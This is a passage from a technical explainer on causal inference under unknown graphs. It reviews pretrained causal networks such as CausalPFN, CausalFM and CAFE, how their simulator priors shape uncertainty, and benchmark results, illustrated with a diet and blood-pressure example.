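The number of wrong arrows is also a poor guide to the number of wrong effects, because one missing cause of a treatment can bias the estimates of its effects on many other variables. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) introduces measures that count the effects a researcher would get wrong by relying on a guessed graph. Peng and colleagues report these measures for CauScale on graphs with 100 variables, assuming the researcher adjusts for the direct causes of each treatment. The share of wrong effects was 8% with linear mechanisms and 37% with neural-network mechanisms, even though CauScale preferred the right direction for 99.5% of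 the arrows in the neural-network case.

A more cautious approach is to report the range of effects across all plausible graphs. Padh, Li and colleagues do this by gradient descent in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025), because there are usually too many graphs to try one by one. The researcher marks some arrows as certain and others as impossible, and the method searches over the rest for the smallest and largest effect. In simulations, the range contained the true effect at least 97% of the time, but on average it was more than twice as wide as necessary.

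They also applied it to data on 747 children from a trial of home visits, with simulated test scores so that the true effect was known. They ran a standard graph-finding algorithm on ten orderings of the variables, treated the arrows it always found as certain and those it never found as impossible, and left the others open. The resulting range for the effect was 2.4 to 7.2, and the true effect was 4.7. Each end of the range varied by about 2 when they resampled the children, so the lower end was not clearly above zero.

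The method assumes no hidden confounding. With an NCM, researchers could drop that assumption by running the max-min search on each plausible graph and taking the range that covers all the results. If the direction of an arrow is uncertain, each direction needs its own search, because including both in one graph would create a loop. With only sodium and blood pressure, the graph in which blood pressure affects sodium always gives a zero effect of sodium on blood pressure, so the range would include zero however large the survey was.

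## Can a network pretrained on simulated causal models avoid the problem?

A researcher who doesn't know the graph can average over the plausible causal models instead of searching each graph separately. Since 2025, researchers have trained networks that do this averaging in a single pass. The networks learn from a simulator that produces random SCMs with known effects, as in Bynum and colleagues' test of identifiability. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reviews these networks and explains how to use them.

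### How the training works

The networks are a kind of prior-data fitted network (PFN), which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022 for ordinary prediction. A PFN is usually a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it takes a whole dataset as its input. For a causal question, each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a random SCM from the simulator. This means choosing a graph, the mechanisms (often small networks with random weights), the noise, and which variables are the treatment, the outcome and the recorded characteristics.
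2. Run the SCM to generate a survey.
3. Intervene on the same SCM to get the true answer, such as the rate of high blood pressure under do(D=1).
4. Give the network the survey but not the SCM. The network outputs a probability distribution q over possible answers, and training adjusts its weights to reduce −log q(true answer).

Many different SCMs can produce nearly the same survey, so the survey doesn't always determine the answer. Suppose that among the simulated SCMs that produce a certain survey, 30% have a rate below 0.3 under do(D=1). A network then scores best on average if it assigns 30% probability to rates below 0.3. With perfect training, the network therefore outputs the Bayesian posterior for the answer, with the simulator as the prior.

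After training, the network answers a question about a new dataset without changing its weights. Real data can't easily replace the simulator, because step 3 needs the true answer for every kind of person under every treatment.

### What each simulator assumes

The main difference between existing networks, according to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), is which causal structures their simulators include. Stith and colleagues compare the first three:

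| Network | What it predicts | Hidden confounding in the simulated SCMs |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | A person's outcome under a treatment | In some of them |
| CausalPFN | The average outcome under a treatment among people with the same recorded characteristics | None |
| CausalFM | The difference between a person's outcomes with and without the treatment | None in one version; two other versions cover instruments and front-door graphs |

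Later networks handle continuous treatments and treatments that change over time, and compute bounds on effects that are not identifiable. *Use What You Know* (2026) lets the researcher add a table of which variables are known to influence which others. For the diet survey, the table could rule out the reversed model, in which blood pressure affects diet, but it would not show how people who eat few vegetables would respond to a new diet.

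What a network predicts also limits what its output can reveal. Do-PFN's target mixes two kinds of uncertainty, about what the true SCM is and about how one person will fare in it. If the outcome is a yes or no, its prediction is a single number. A network that was sure the rate of high blood pressure was 0.43 would give the same output as one that thought it could be anything from 0.211 to 0.648. (Do-PFN currently accepts only continuous outcomes, where the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed in a less obvious way.)

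CausalFM's target is a level 3 quantity because it depends on a person's outcomes both with and without treatment. No trial can distinguish the earlier pair of models, whose treated outcomes are 2 + 2U and 2 − 2U. But the treatment's effect on a person is 2 + U in the first and 2 − 3U in the second, so individual effects vary three times as much in the second. The spread of CausalFM's predictions therefore depends on its simulator, even with unlimited data and no hidden confounding.

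### The diet survey with different simulators

The diet survey allows any rate from 0.211 to 0.648 under do(D=1), and the true rate is 0.469. Suppose that a simulator leaves out hidden confounding in some of its SCMs, and that in the others every rate in this range is equally likely. Suppose also that both kinds of SCM produce surveys like this one equally often. The survey is then no evidence about which kind is right, however many people it includes. With an enormous survey, a perfectly trained network would give these answers:

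| Share of simulated SCMs with hidden confounding | 95% interval for the rate under do(D=1) | Contains 0.469? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.222 to 0.637 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.233 to 0.627 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.375 to 0.430 | No |
| 0% | 0.375 only | No |

The first two intervals are nearly as wide as the range the survey allows. The last two are narrow only because the simulator contains few or no SCMs that could have produced a different answer. With no hidden confounding in the simulator, more data makes the network more confident in the wrong answer. Its interval would be roughly 0.30 to 0.45 for a survey of 256 people and 0.367 to 0.383 for one of 25,600.

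The designers of these networks have proved theorems consistent with this. Stith and colleagues report that CausalPFN's estimate converges to the true average outcome exactly when that outcome is identifiable within the set of SCMs the simulator can produce. CausalFM's designers proved that if the simulator includes SCMs that fit the same data but have different effects, the posterior can't recover the true effect even from infinite data. Stith and colleagues see this as a strong argument for simulators in which the effect is always identifiable. But restricting the simulator adds no information to the survey, just as fitting NCMs from too small a class does not.

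### Agreement with standard estimators

Even if no variables are hidden, a network's prior could still distort its answers. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) study how a network's estimate of the average treatment effect behaves as the data grow, in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*. Ideally, the network's posterior approaches the bell curve that an efficient standard estimator would give, so the prior stops mattering. Statisticians call this kind of result a Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

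Melnychuk and colleagues found that existing networks can't guarantee this, because their simulators rarely produce strong confounding, even by recorded variables. When a simulator draws the mechanisms for the treatment and the outcome separately, the two often depend on different characteristics. For example, if each depends on 5 characteristics chosen at random from 100, they have none in common 77% of the time. They sampled 512 datasets from each network's simulator and found that the true effect was usually close to the plain difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people. A network trained on such datasets starts with a strong prior that the plain difference is about right, and data may correct this prior too slowly.

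The networks also give a separate distribution for each kind of person, and these distributions don't determine the uncertainty of the average effect. Suppose the predicted effect for each of 100 people has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average effect has a standard deviation of 0.02 if the errors are independent and 0.2 if they are perfectly correlated. Melnychuk and colleagues address this by generating imaginary extra data from the network's predictions, updating the predictions each time, and repeating the process to see how much whole sets of predictions vary.

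To remove the bias, they correct each of these sets of predictions. For a person with treatment A (0 or 1) and outcome Y, the corrected effect is

(A − π)/(π(1 − π)) × (Y − μ_A) + μ_1 − μ_0

where π is the predicted probability that a person like this gets the treatment, and μ_1 and μ_0 are the predicted average outcomes with and without it. Suppose a person had a 20% chance of treatment, received it and recovered, and the network had predicted a recovery rate of 0.6 for such people. The correction adds 0.4/0.2 = 2 to this person's term. Averaged over everyone, these additions cancel if the predictions are right and shift the estimate if they are wrong.

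With this correction, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds if three conditions are met:

- The error in 1/π times the error in μ shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. For example, both errors could shrink like n^(−0.3).
- The treatment probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and the prediction errors stay within fixed limits.
- The set of plausible functions is not too flexible.

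Melnychuk and colleagues tested the first condition on TabPFN, a PFN for ordinary prediction from tables. The product of the errors, multiplied by √n, fell at first but rose above about 5,000 rows, because TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly. They conclude that current networks lack formal guarantees for large samples and are mainly useful for medium-sized datasets.

The correction helped most in simulations with strong confounding. On 77 benchmark datasets, it made TabPFN's uncertainty match the standard estimator's more often, but uncorrected CausalPFN was the closest match more often than either corrected version. Melnychuk and colleagues suggest that these datasets had about as much confounding as CausalPFN's simulator, and that training on counterfactual data had already removed much of CausalPFN's bias.

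The theorem assumes no hidden confounding, so it guarantees only that the network will agree with a standard estimator. For the diet survey, that estimator converges to the survey's 32-point difference instead of the true 19 points.

### Tests in which nothing is hidden

Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, tested CausalPFN and TabPFN on simulated patients based on two real medical datasets. One scenario was about whether cutting a muscle near the pancreas during an endoscopic procedure affects the risk of pancreatitis. The other was about whether chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery affects the risk of death or recurrence within five years. The simulated treatment depended only on recorded characteristics, and every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment, so CausalPFN's assumptions were true. They simulated 1,000 datasets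 of each size and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true effect. These are the results with 1,000 patients per dataset:

| Method | Pancreatitis | Breast cancer | Longest time per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 95.4% | 5 seconds |
| TabPFN, predicting outcomes | 88.1% | 86.4% | 4.6 hours |
| TabPFN, weighting by treatment probability | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.2 hours |
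| CausalPFN | 54.3% | 67.6% | 10 seconds |

TabPFN was slow because each interval required repeating the analysis on 599 resampled datasets. CausalPFN was fast, but its intervals were too narrow and its estimates were biased. In the pancreatitis scenario, its coverage fell from 76.3% with 200 patients to 54.3% with 1,000. Its average error there was 0.031, about half the error with no adjustment (0.060). We would expect this pattern from a prior that favours weak confounding, although Mourao and colleagues did not test that explanation. Even with the bias removed, coverage was only 84% and 74%, which they suspect is partly due to how the intervals are constructed.

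Stith and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether Mourao and colleagues calibrated CausalPFN before these tests. Calibration could widen the intervals but would not by itself remove the bias.

Stith and colleagues' own benchmark was more favourable. It uses data from a study of a job-training programme, with outcomes simulated so that the true effects are known and nothing is hidden. CausalPFN's error on the average effect was 17% of the true effect in one dataset and 24% in the other. A method that fits a separate outcome model for each treatment group had errors of 28% and 4%, and weighting by treatment probability had errors of 15% and 8%. CausalPFN predicted effects for particular kinds of people about as well as the best tuned method, and took 18 seconds compared with that method's 30 minutes. Do-PFN and CausalFM had errors of 88% to 95% on the average effect because their estimates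 shrank towards zero. Jesse Cresswell, who co-wrote the review, also helped to develop CausalPFN, but the code and results are public.

### Counterfactuals without a known graph

*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to answer level 3 questions. The network takes a dataset, everything recorded about one person, and a new treatment value, and predicts that person's outcome under the new treatment. The simulator generates each pair of outcomes, with and without the intervention, from the same noise.

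The simulated SCMs have no hidden confounding, and all their mechanisms are additive, a special case of the invertible mechanisms in an earlier section. Han and colleagues prove that in this class the observational distribution and the graph together determine each person's counterfactual outcome. The proof requires that the functions are continuous, the averages are finite, and the intervention doesn't create combinations of parent values outside the range of the data. The data determine each function except for an added constant. If one model's function is 5 higher than another's, its noise is 5 lower, so the difference cancels when we compute the person's outcome.

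If several graphs fit the data, each implies its own answer. Han and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, the posterior converges to a mixture of these answers, weighted by the probability of each graph. It narrows to a single answer only if all the graphs imply the same one.

They tested this with three normal variables, a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X, each with variance 1 and with covariance 1/2 between every pair. Six linear models fit these data perfectly, one for each order of the variables. Suppose a person has T = 1 and Y = 0.5, and we set T to −1. The models disagree about the new value of Y:

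- In the three models where Y comes before T, it stays at 0.5.
- In the two models where T comes first, it falls to −0.5.
- In the model with the order X, T, Y, it falls to about −0.17.

CAFE's simulator treats all six orders alike, so the correct posterior gives these values probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The typical gap between CAFE's average prediction and the average of this posterior fell from 0.46 with 50 rows to 0.09 with 1,000. For DECI, an earlier method that learns a distribution over graphs, the gap was 0.24 with 1,000 rows. DECI put 93% of its probability on two graphs that can't produce these data, possibly because its prior favours graphs with few arrows.

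Han and colleagues also compared CAFE with seven other methods, none of which received the true graph. CAFE had the smallest error on six of seven simulated datasets where the graph is identifiable. They then used simulators that break CAFE's assumptions. One, a model of a factory that assembles hydraulic valves, has 104 unobserved variables. The methods had to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. At the lower of two forces, CAFE was right for 98% of parts, but assuming that the result never changes was right for 93% or 94%. At the higher force, CAFE and one other method were right for every part, while assuming no change was right for at most 12%. In a model of Tuscan vineyards, CAFE's errors for sugar and acidity were 21% and 59% smaller than those of the next best method.

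These results show that hidden variables don't always ruin CAFE's predictions, but its simulator includes no hidden confounding, so CAFE can't learn to be uncertain about it. In the earlier example, sodium and blood pressure each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Suppose one extra unit of sodium raises blood pressure by 0.3, and a hidden factor accounts for the rest of the covariance. A model without hidden confounding must put the effect at 0.6 if sodium affects blood pressure and at 0 if blood pressure affects sodium. For linear models with normal noise and a prior that treats both directions alike, the ideal posterior gives each of these values a probability of 1/2 and gives 0.3 no probability, however large the survey.

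Han and colleagues tested the effect of a restricted simulator by training a second version of CAFE only on SCMs in which the treatment affects nothing except the outcome. On such data, it did about as well as the full version. On data where the outcome affects the treatment, its error rose from 0.00 to 1.20 in one test, though the correct answer was that the outcome would not change.

Where the restricted version works, we can also answer the individual question using a network that only estimates average outcomes. We take the person's actual outcome and add the estimated difference between the average outcomes under the new and old treatments. For CCPFN, a network for continuous treatments, this reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.04 in one test, close to CAFE's 0.03. In a test where the treatment affected a recorded characteristic, the error was still 0.68 after the same adjustment, compared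 with 0.06 for CAFE.

### Agents that adapt to change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that can seem to conflict with all this. It is about an agent that chooses actions to earn a reward and adapts when its environment changes. The changes are interventions that alter the mechanisms of single variables, and mixtures of such interventions. If the agent chooses optimally under every such change, then for almost all environments one can work out from its choices the causal graph and the joint distribution of the variables that influence the reward. If its choices are only nearly optimal, one can work out an approximate causal model. The theorem assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect those variables and that no single strategy is best under every change.

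The diet model shows how an agent's choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose that an agent earns a reward for correctly guessing whether a random person has high blood pressure. We put everyone on the high-vegetable diet and give a randomly chosen share s of them a drug that always causes high blood pressure. The rate of high blood pressure is then s + (1 − s) × 0.469, which passes one half when s is 1/17, or about 6%, so the best guess changes there from "normal" to "high". If we gradually increase s and see the agent change its guess at 1/17, we can calculate that the rate under do(D=1) is 120/256. An agent that relied on the survey's 0.375 would switch at 20% and would guess wrong for every share between 6% and 20%.

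This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the changes supply interventional information. An agent that switches at the right point must know the rate under do(D=1), which no survey of diet and blood pressure can determine. It could have learned the rate from experiments, practice in populations where somebody had changed people's diets, or assumptions that happen to be true. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows what a successful agent must know, but not that training on observational data can produce one. A pretrained causal network also gets interventional information in training, from the simulated true answers, but that information is about the simulator's SCMs. It applies to the diet survey only as far as the simulator resembles the real population.
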